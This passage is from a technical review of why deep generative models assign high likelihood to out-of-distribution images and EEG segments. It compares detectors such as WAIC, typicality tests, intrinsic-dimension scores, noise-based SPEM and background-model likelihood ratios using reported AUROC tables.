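The same formula describes a mixture of experts with equal prior weights, but each expert in a mixture models a different source, so the log ratio between two experts is evidence about where an input came from. The members of an ensemble all approximate one distribution, so an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 has no member that models house numbers, and the log ratios between its members reflect differences in initialisation and training.

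The spread of the member models' scores might still indicate novelty, if the models give similar scores to familiar images, where the training data constrain them, and different scores to unfamiliar ones.

### WAIC and its conflicting results

Choi and colleagues combined the average score with this spread, using the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a statistic for estimating how well a Bayesian model will predict new data:

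WAIC(x) = mean of log p_m(x) − variance of log p_m(x)

The mean and variance are over the models m in the ensemble, here five models trained from different starting points. A low value marks the input as OOD.

Glow assigns house numbers an average log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than CIFAR-10 test images. For WAIC to reverse this average ranking, the variance across models must be larger for house numbers by at least the same number. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would be enough, which is less than 1 percent of their log-likelihood. Small differences between trained models can therefore decide whether WAIC works. The result also depends on the unit, because switching from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08.

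WAIC separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly when it used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) repeated the test with five flow-matching models and got much worse results. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise to an image along a continuous path. This produces a continuous normalizing flow, which gives log-likelihoods in the same way as the probability-flow ODE of a diffusion model. The table compares the AUROC of one model's likelihood with that of WAIC.

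| Models | Trained on | Unfamiliar images | One model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Glow, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Flow matching, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| Flow matching, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 |
| Flow matching, 2026 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 |
| Flow matching, 2026 | SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 |
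| Flow matching, 2026 | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 |
| Flow matching, 2026 | CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 |

In five of the six flow-matching tests, WAIC moved the AUROC closer to 0.5, improving the results where likelihood ranked the images backwards and worsening them where likelihood worked. Subtracting a variance that carries little information about which dataset an image came from would have roughly this effect. When Bomatter and colleagues plotted the variance for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two distributions overlapped heavily. They suggest that flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than Glow, so the five models disagree too little for WAIC to work, but they did not train a Glow ensemble to test this.

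Choi and colleagues were surprised that WAIC worked. They fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian and found that WAIC, like likelihood, was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance. Glow maps SVHN house numbers closer to the centre of its Gaussian than it maps CIFAR-10 images, so they expected WAIC to accept the house numbers. But the distance from the centre varied more between their models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10.

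WAIC's gains were uneven even in the original experiments. For variational autoencoders trained on Fashion-MNIST, it raised the AUROC on handwritten digits from 0.423 to 0.766. The researchers had retrained these autoencoders with more emphasis on accurate reconstruction after an early version did poorly on every unfamiliar dataset. An engineer with no unfamiliar examples would not have known to make that change. On CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, WAIC scored 0.504, while a classifier-based detector scored 0.842. On fraudulent credit-card transactions, WAIC scored 0.947 and a single model scored 0.946.

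### Blur and noise in newer image models

*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes continuous flows as understudied for this task, partly because computing each likelihood requires many network evaluations. Bomatter and colleagues took about six minutes to score 1,000 images on a modern GPU.

Their single-model results show the same asymmetry reported in 2018. Likelihood under a model trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.980, but likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 detects SVHN images with an AUROC of only 0.105. Among the pooled test images from both sets, the 150 with the lowest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model all came from CIFAR-10.

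Resizing can also distort such comparisons. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA portraits to the size of CIFAR-10 images. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images instead makes them blurry, and the blur can be enough to tell the two sets apart. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CelebA was 0.999 with enlarged images and 0.502 with shrunken ones.

They also altered the CIFAR-10 test images in 19 ways and measured whether likelihood could separate the altered images from the originals. The AUROC averaged 0.59 but varied widely between alterations. It was 1.00 for all four kinds of added noise, but only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for changed contrast, which usually gave the images higher likelihoods than the originals.

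Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. Both models assigned high likelihoods to images of house numbers and so failed to detect them as out-of-distribution. They then added random noise to the house numbers. The AUROC rose steadily with the amount of noise and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01.

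### Replication on EEG recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, looked for the same failure outside image data, using electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained flow-matching models on two hospital collections, TUAB (more than 2,300 participants) and CAUEEG (1,122 participants). Each input was a two-second segment from 19 channels at 100 measurements per second, or 3,800 values.

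The OOD inputs are test segments altered in ways that could result from different equipment or a processing mistake. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing altered segments from the originals by their likelihood.

| Alteration | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Remove frequencies above 45 Hz | 0.461 | 0.446 |
| Remove frequencies above 30 Hz | 0.246 | 0.186 |
| Remove frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.007 |
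| Sample at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Remove frequencies below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Shuffle all the channels | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Measure voltages relative to one central electrode | 0.950 | 0.992 |

Removing high frequencies smooths the signal, and the more the researchers removed, the higher the likelihood of the altered segments. Using the wrong sampling rate has a similar effect because it makes the signal appear stretched. In the unaltered test data, completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods, much like blank images, and segments with large artefacts had the lowest. Likelihood did detect shuffled channels and changed reference electrodes.

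The researchers gradually enlarged the TUAB training set, starting from 125 segments, and measured how well several scores detected the wrong sampling rate. As the training set grew, likelihood became worse at detecting it, while other scores from the same generative model generally improved.

These errors could matter in a clinic. Bomatter and Gouk also trained a separate network to classify TUAB segments as normal or abnormal, which was 80.5 percent accurate on unaltered segments. On segments with the wrong sampling rate, its accuracy fell to almost 50 percent, the chance level. A likelihood threshold would accept most of these segments, since they tend to score better than the originals. A different test on the same generative model, which maps each segment back to noise and checks whether the noise looks Gaussian, separated them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.989. Bomatter and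 Gouk helped develop that test, so its advantage needs independent confirmation.

Low likelihood can still be a useful warning in some applications. *FlowGuard* (2026) applies flow matching to the traffic that reaches an intrusion detector for energy systems, to catch attackers who try to copy the detector by sending it artificial queries and recording its answers. The method flags queries whose likelihood falls below the range of legitimate ones. But the paper warns that engineers must check for each dataset and model whether unfamiliar inputs score low or high. They cannot determine this from legitimate queries alone.

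## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood

A model's average score on unfamiliar inputs depends on how badly the model fits them and on how varied they are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use a standard identity to separate these two effects and show that unfamiliar inputs can score higher than familiar ones even if the model matches the distribution of familiar inputs exactly. Other researchers attribute the high scores to errors in the trained models.

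### Entropy and the average score

The entropy of a distribution measures how varied its samples are. It is the average negative log-probability, or log-density, of those samples:

H(Q) = −E_Q[log q(x)]

Let P be the in-distribution source, Q an unfamiliar source and M a model trained on data from P, with densities p, q and m. For any input from Q,

log m(x) = log q(x) − log(q(x) / m(x))

Averaging over Q turns the first term into −H(Q) and the second into the KL divergence of Q from M:

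E_Q[log m(x)] = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ M)

The same steps for P give −H(P) − KL(P ‖ M). Subtracting one from the other gives the average lead of familiar inputs over unfamiliar ones:

E_P[log m(x)] − E_Q[log m(x)] = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and M the model. The average log-likelihood of familiar inputs minus that of unfamiliar inputs is H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M), so familiar inputs score higher on average only if this sum is positive. A poor fit to Q increases the sum by lowering the scores of Q's inputs, and KL(P ‖ M) subtracts little when the model is well trained. The entropy difference H(Q) − H(P) can be negative, however, because familiar inputs may be more varied than unfamiliar ones. Better training cannot change this difference, since neither entropy depends on the model.

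Suppose P and M are both N(0, I), the standard Gaussian in many dimensions, and Q is N(0, 0.25 I), which has the same centre but half the standard deviation in each dimension.

| Quantity | Nats per dimension |
|---|---|
| H(P) | 1.419 |
| H(Q) | 0.726 |
| KL(P ‖ M) | 0 |
| KL(Q ‖ M) | 0.318 |
| Average lead of P over Q | −0.375 |

Although the model is exact, inputs from Q score 0.375 nats per dimension higher, or 1,152 nats for a small colour image with 3,072 dimensions. A ratio test against an exact model of Q ranks the same inputs correctly. For inputs from Q, log(q(x) / m(x)) averages KL(Q ‖ M), so the ratio favours Q by 0.318 nats per dimension, or about 977 nats in total.

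These are averages, but a detector classifies individual inputs, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend the result to them. Suppose Q's inputs score μ higher on average, and the difference in score between a random input from Q and one from the other source has variance σ². Then Q's input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In one dimension, the narrower Gaussian's input scores higher about 70 percent of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, the probability is at least 99.8 percent by this bound, because μ² grows with the square of the number of dimensions while σ² grows only linearly.

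It is harder to establish whether entropy explains the results on images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that CIFAR-10 is plainly more complex than SVHN, but they ran no experiments, and estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is difficult. A model's average negative log-likelihood on its own data is at least the entropy of that data, so published scores imply that SVHN's entropy is at most about 2.06 bits per dimension. But the CIFAR-10 model's score of 3.46 on its own test images is the sum of CIFAR-10's entropy and the model's misfit, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

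#### When a ratio cancels the entropy

Suppose a detector compares M with a reference model R, which might be a background model or an image compressor. For inputs from Q, H(Q) appears in both average scores and cancels:

E_Q[log m(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ M)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this cancellation is why likelihood ratios have worked better than plain likelihood. It doesn't remove the problem for every reference, however. If R is uniform over 256 levels, KL(Q ‖ R) is 8 − H(Q) bits per dimension, so the entropy term returns and the test is again Bishop's density threshold. The argument therefore requires R to fit the unfamiliar inputs at least roughly as well as the familiar ones, and a uniform distribution fits simple images worse than varied ones.

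### Typical sets and the typicality test

In 3,072 dimensions, nearly every draw from N(0, I) lies about 55 units (√3,072) from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but there is so little volume nearby that almost no draws land there. Draws from the narrower Gaussian lie about 28 units out, where N(0, I) has a higher density than at 55 units but almost never produces a sample.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that something similar happens with images. It would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it assigns house numbers high likelihoods. They propose to accept inputs from the model's typical set, which contains nearly all of its samples, instead of accepting every input with a high density. A batch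 of n inputs belongs to the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood is within ε of the model's entropy:

| −(1/n) Σ log m(x_i) − H(M) | ≤ ε

The test works as follows:

1. Estimate H(M) by averaging the negative log-likelihood of the training images. Averaging over images sampled from the model is the more obvious method, but it detected unfamiliar data less well.
2. Draw many random batches of n images, with replacement, from held-out familiar data, and compute the left-hand side for each.
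3. Set ε at the value that 99 percent of these batches stay below.
4. Flag a new batch if its value exceeds ε.

In the Gaussian example, the test can detect an unfamiliar input on its own, because Q's inputs score 1,152 nats higher than P's on average, while the scores of P's inputs have a standard deviation of about 39 nats. Scores of real images vary much more, so familiar and unfamiliar sets overlap and the test usually needs a batch. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that Nalisnick and colleagues flagged. NotMNIST contains pictures of letters in many typefaces.

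| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
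| Variational autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The test wrongly flagged at most 5 percent of familiar batches. With batches of ten images, it reliably detected the best-known failure cases, including images of house numbers scored by a model trained on CIFAR-10. A t-test for a difference in mean log-likelihood did nearly as well with Glow, so most of the gain comes from flagging scores that are unusual in either direction.

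The test fails when unfamiliar inputs get similar scores to familiar ones. Under PixelCNN, the scores of letters and clothing overlap almost perfectly. A Glow model trained on celebrity portraits gives CIFAR-10 images nearly the same scores as portraits, and the full CIFAR-10 test set was closer to the estimated entropy than the held-out portraits were. On CIFAR-100 images, with a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20 percent of 150-image batches.

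Requiring a batch is also a strong restriction. A detector that judges images one at a time has no batch to use, and high and low scores in a mixed batch can average out to a normal score.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the typicality test accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not of the incoming data. In a variant of the Gaussian example, each value of an unfamiliar input comes from N(0.866, 0.25). The average of x² is then 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, as for N(0, 1), so these inputs receive the same average score under M as familiar ones. The typicality test therefore accepts them as familiar, although a likelihood ratio would favour their own model over M by 0.69 nats per dimension.

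#### Is the typical set the right set?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In a version of their example, a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time is tossed 100 times. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the sequence of 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any single sequence with 75 heads. Swapping one of the 75-head sequences for the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so the typical set is not the only small set with high probability. Its special property is that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why OOD detection should need that.

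The objection is correct, but whether 100 heads in 100 flips is suspicious depends on the alternative. It is overwhelming evidence of a two-headed coin if someone might have substituted one, and the least suspicious result possible if the only alternative is a coin biased towards tails. Choosing the typical set therefore amounts to a guess about the alternative, just as choosing a density threshold does.

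### Reordering densities by changing coordinates

The dependence of densities on the choice of coordinates is a problem for density thresholds and typicality tests alike. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, by Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh, starts from the principle that re-encoding an input without losing information shouldn't change whether it counts as an anomaly. Densities violate this principle. If f is an invertible function of a single variable and z = f(x), the same volume correction as in a normalizing flow gives

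p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so larger values are more common. In the coordinate z = x², the density is 2x / 2x = 1 everywhere, so no density threshold can separate any two points. In the coordinate z = x³, the density is 2x / 3x² = 2 / (3x), which is highest for the smallest values. The table shows p and a second density q, which is uniform in x, at two points in each coordinate.

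| | x = 0.2 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p, original coordinate | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| p, after z = x² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| p, after z = x³ | 3.33 | 0.74 |
| q, original coordinate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| q, after z = x³ | 8.33 | 0.41 |
| Ratio p / q, original coordinate | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| Ratio p / q, after z = x³ | 0.40 | 1.80 |

Changing coordinates from x to f(x) = x³ can reverse which of two points has the higher density under p. The likelihood ratio at each point doesn't change, because both densities are divided by |f′(x)|, which cancels. In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant cancels in the same way. KL divergences are averages of log ratios, so they don't change either. The entropies of continuous distributions do change, so the entropy difference between two sources depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

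Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable transformation can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some invertible transformation makes the density at each point equal the score. Typicality tests are also vulnerable, because in coordinates where the density is 1 everywhere, every input has a log-density of 0, which is also the entropy, so every input looks typical.

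They also show that knowing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of one ordinary point and one anomalous point while leaving the distribution unchanged. So a flow that maps its training data to a perfect Gaussian may still map unusual images to high-density regions of that Gaussian.

The proofs concern continuous inputs. As the paper acknowledges, the same construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete inputs, because relabelling the possible images one for one doesn't change their probabilities. PixelCNN can assign probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, and it also gives higher probabilities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

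### Estimation error

Explanations that assume an exact model work only if the familiar source could have produced the unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible for the standard image pairs. For example, nobody would expect to get a house number by collecting more of CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. If CIFAR-10's true distribution gives house numbers zero density, an exact model would too, and a simple likelihood threshold would reject all of them. A change of coordinates would not alter this, because a density of zero stays zero. The high likelihoods must then come from errors in the trained model.

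A model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones with almost no change in its average log-likelihood or its generated samples. Suppose the familiar source produces a million different images with equal probability, and the unfamiliar source produces 10,000 others. If a model spreads 99 percent of its probability evenly over the familiar images and 1 percent evenly over the unfamiliar ones, each familiar image has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each unfamiliar one has 1.00 × 10⁻⁶. Every unfamiliar image is then more likely than every familiar one, but the average log-likelihood of familiar images is only 0.01 nats lower than if the model gave unfamiliar images no probability. If there were only 100 unfamiliar images, 0.01 percent of the probability would be enough to make them more likely. The average log-likelihood would then fall by 0.0001 nats, and only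 one generated image in 10,000 would be unfamiliar.

The published scores suggest that the share of probability on house numbers is far smaller than that. Suppose, for simplicity, that all possible house-number images are equally common and all receive the average score under the CIFAR-10 model. Given their entropy, there are at most about 2⁶³¹⁹ such images, and the model gives each a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹. Together they receive at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the model's probability, so in practice the model would never generate one.

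Zhang and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why the typicality test works. If a model gives unfamiliar images scores that are too high, a test that flags unusually high scores corrects for that error. The detection rates in the typicality experiments are therefore compatible with both explanations.

#### Which cases each account covers

If the two sources overlap, as the two Gaussians do, entropy alone can make unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. A better model will not fix this and can even do worse. Zhang and colleagues treated a pretrained Glow as the true source, trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples, and used both to detect celebrity portraits. The original reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the copy 0.98, because the copy's errors lowered the scores of the portraits more than those of familiar images.

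If the sources don't overlap, an exact model's average log-likelihood for the unfamiliar inputs is minus infinity, so any trained model that returns a finite average is wrong. For this reason, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem. Their identity still applies to the trained model's scores, but KL(Q ‖ M) is then finite only because M is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the supports of two image sources are disjoint. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive everywhere. That is true, but a positive density can be tiny. If every value of a house-number image differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by ten standard deviations of the noise, its log-density is 50 nats per dimension lower than a photograph's. Overlap this slight would not justify a high score, so estimation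 error looks like the better explanation for house numbers. For sources that share inputs, such as two collections of similar photographs, the entropy of each source matters even with an exact model.

### Local pixel correlations in flows

Estimation error does not explain why models mistakenly assign high likelihood to smooth, simple images rather than to random static. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes this error to the way flows process images.

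They studied RealNVP and Glow, which consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and feeds them to a small network, which computes a shift t and a log-scale s for each of the other pixels:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The layer adds the sum of all the s values to the log-likelihood. A large s increases this sum, but it also moves y away from zero, where the Gaussian density is highest. It therefore gives a net increase in likelihood only if −t accurately predicts x. If the prediction is within 0.01 of the true value, a scale of 100 keeps y within 1 and adds 4.6 nats. If the error is 0.1, a scale of only 10 gives the same y, and it adds 2.3 nats. An image thus receives a high likelihood when its pixels are easy to predict from one another, regardless of what it depicts.

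In the standard design, a layer predicts pixels in a checkerboard pattern from their neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any image, so a network trained only on clothing also predicts the pixels of handwritten digits well. Large patches of a single colour are the easiest to predict, which is consistent with the high scores of house numbers and blank images.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made layers predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected, but the later layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, which the flow had not been trained on. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. This mechanism also works on any structured image.

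Interfering with both mechanisms improved detection, which is stronger evidence than the visualisations alone. The researchers inserted a narrow bottleneck into the small networks to stop them from copying detailed pixel information. This reversed the failure for flows trained on Fashion-MNIST, so that clothing scored higher than digits. For flows trained on celebrity portraits, the gap narrowed, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than the portraits. A new arrangement that made information pass through more layers before reuse had similarly mixed results.

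Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows can clearly separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when trained to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. But the same flow gave celebrity portraits about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images, so the separation didn't extend to a third dataset. Zhang and colleagues did a similar experiment with an autoregressive model and found that the likelihood of familiar images could remain high. Maximum-likelihood training alone doesn't lead either kind of model to such solutions.

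This evidence comes from one family of flows, and Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesise that other flows behave similarly. A related explanation is plausible for autoregressive models, since they also predict pixels from nearby ones, but the coupling-layer experiments don't test it.

### High density in a small volume

A preference for smooth images doesn't explain how a model can give them such high densities and still model its training data well. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an input can vary while remaining on the surface around which the data lie. Points on a circle drawn on paper have a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although specifying their positions on the paper takes two coordinates.

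The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very small region can have a high density and almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first, which represents the familiar data, is shaped like a pancake, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The second is far away and shaped like a needle, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. It has only a small share δ of the probability.

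The centre of the needle has a higher density than the centre of the pancake whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the needle's centre is about ten times as dense as the pancake's, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. Making the needle thinner raises its density without increasing its total probability.

This also explains why the failure runs in one direction. Complex images vary in more directions than simple ones and fill more volume, so a model trained on simple images can't give them high densities without giving them a lot of probability. It would then generate complex images, and its fit to the training data would suffer. Simpler images fill less volume, so a model trained on complex images can give them higher densities with almost no loss of fit. The pixel correlations suggest why flows actually assign these higher densities.

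Kamkari and colleagues turn the explanation into a detector for single inputs, which accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. One way to estimate the dimension uses a diffusion model:

1. Add a little noise to the input many times.
2. For each noisy copy, compute the direction in which the model's density rises fastest. Close to the surface where the data lie, these directions are perpendicular to it.
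3. Count the independent directions, and subtract that number from the total number of dimensions.

An image of a house number should then have a high likelihood but a low dimension, so the detector would reject it. Kamkari and colleagues report that the method matches or beats the best earlier detectors built on the same models. The argument linking dimension to probability is heuristic, worked out for simple Gaussians and applied to images by analogy.

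### Adding noise to raise the entropy of unfamiliar inputs

If low entropy helps unfamiliar inputs score well, raising it should lower their scores. Kim and Yoon, whose experiment with noisy house numbers supports this, also prove a lower bound on the average lead of familiar inputs. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to d-dimensional inputs from Q, the lead is at least

(d/2) · log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ M)

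The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy inputs, and it rises with σ. In the example with two Gaussians, noise with a variance of 0.75 widens Q until it is identical to P. With more noise, Q becomes wider than P and a density threshold starts to work, but it then largely detects the added noise.

A detector can't add noise only to unfamiliar inputs, because it doesn't know which ones they are. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), therefore uses a separate network to decide how much to add:

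1. Pass the training images through a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and store the resulting features.
2. Compute the features of a test image and find λ, its highest cosine similarity to any stored image.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the test image.
4. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow, and flag it if the likelihood is low.

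An image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. The table gives the AUROC for single images on all ten dataset pairs. Every likelihood comes from a Residual Flow, a type of normalizing flow. The typicality column uses how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average for familiar images, and the last column uses λ without the flow.

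| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.878 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
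| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM improves on plain likelihood for every pair, with the largest gains on the three involving unfamiliar house numbers. But similarity alone matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs and trails by only 0.0003 on the other. Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM beats similarity alone. They consider plain likelihood the fair comparison, because the pretrained network gives SPEM information that the other likelihood methods lack.

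In a variant, Kim and Yoon discarded the test image and gave the flow pure noise scaled by 1 − λ. This worked about as well as SPEM, with an AUROC of 0.994 for house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model. They conclude that entropy, rather than what an image depicts, largely determines the ranking. The variant shows that a flow's likelihood responds strongly to the amount of noise, but it is weak evidence about why real images score as they do, because the flow receives no information about the image except λ.

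To test whether the flow contributes anything, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. These numbers alone gave an AUROC of about 0.76. With a flow trained on SVHN, SPEM reached 0.816 on CIFAR-10, 0.819 on CIFAR-100 and 0.785 on CelebA, so the likelihood did add information. But without added noise, the flow's likelihood had scored at least 0.995 on the same three pairs. Adding noise can therefore greatly weaken a detector that worked well without it when the similarity signal is poor.

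## Correcting likelihood with a background model

Almost any image model gives smooth, simple images a high likelihood, whatever its training data. If two models share this tendency, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other should remove most of it. A detector can therefore compare its model of the familiar data with a background model, a broader or cruder model that represents inputs in general. The background model replaces p_out in the likelihood-ratio test.

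### Training on perturbed data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build the background model by damaging the training data. They wanted to identify bacteria from short fragments of DNA, for instance in the blood of a patient with sepsis. By the estimates they cite, 60 to 80 percent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown, and a classifier may confidently assign these to one of the bacteria in its training data. Their method works as follows:

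1. Train a generative model p on the familiar data.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data. At each position of each input, with probability μ, replace the value with a random one (one of the four DNA letters, or one of the 256 levels of a pixel).
3. Train a second model p_b, with the same architecture, on the perturbed copy. A penalty on large weights can help to stop this model from memorising details.
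4. For a new input, compute LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_b(x), and flag the input if the result is low.

The random changes should destroy the patterns that make the familiar data distinctive, such as a characteristic DNA sequence or the outline of a shoe. They should largely preserve broad statistics, such as how often each letter occurs or how much of an image is black. Scoring an input with both models takes twice as much computation as scoring it with one.

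#### How the shared terms cancel

Ren and colleagues divide the positions of an input into a background part B, which follows statistics common to many kinds of input, and a semantic part S, which carries the patterns specific to the familiar data. An autoregressive model's log-likelihood is a sum over positions, so the difference between the two models splits in the same way:

LLR(x) = Σ_{d∈B} log [p(x_d | x_<d) / p_b(x_d | x_<d)] + Σ_{d∈S} log [p(x_d | x_<d) / p_b(x_d | x_<d)]

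The method assumes that both models predict the background equally well, so that the first sum is close to zero. It also assumes that the main model assigns higher probability than the background model to familiar semantic patterns, so that the second sum is large for familiar inputs. The detector uses only the total of the two sums, so positions do not need to be labeled as background or semantic.

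A made-up DNA example shows the effect. Each sequence has 100 background letters and a five-letter motif. In the background, both models give G and C a probability of 0.35 each, and A and T 0.15 each. In the motif, the main model gives each correct letter a probability of 0.8 and each wrong letter 0.067, while the background model gives every letter 0.25. The familiar sequence has the correct motif and a background with 70 G's and C's in total. The unfamiliar one has all five motif letters wrong and 90 G's and C's in its background.

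| Sequence | Main model (nats) | Background model (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −131.5 | −137.3 | 5.8 |
| Unfamiliar | −127.0 | −120.4 | −6.6 |

The main model alone assigns a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar sequence, because the extra G's and C's add 16.9 nats and the wrong motif subtracts only 12.4. The 16.9 nats cancel when the background model's log-likelihood is subtracted from the main model's, so the motif determines which sequence scores higher.

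Real perturbations satisfy the first assumption only approximately. Drawing replacements evenly from the four letters pulls the share of G's and C's towards one half. With μ = 0.2, that share would fall from 70 to 66 percent, and a background model that learned the new share would leave about 3.7 of the 16.9 nats uncancelled. The choice of μ is a compromise between the two assumptions, because a higher μ would leave more nats uncancelled, while a lower μ would keep more of the motif in the perturbed data, where the background model could learn it too.

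### Results on images and bacterial genomes

The example is based on a problem that Ren and colleagues found in real genomes. GC-content, the share of G's and C's, ranges from 16.5 to 75 percent across bacteria, and it strongly affected the log-likelihood under their model. An unfamiliar sequence could get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern typical of the familiar bacteria.

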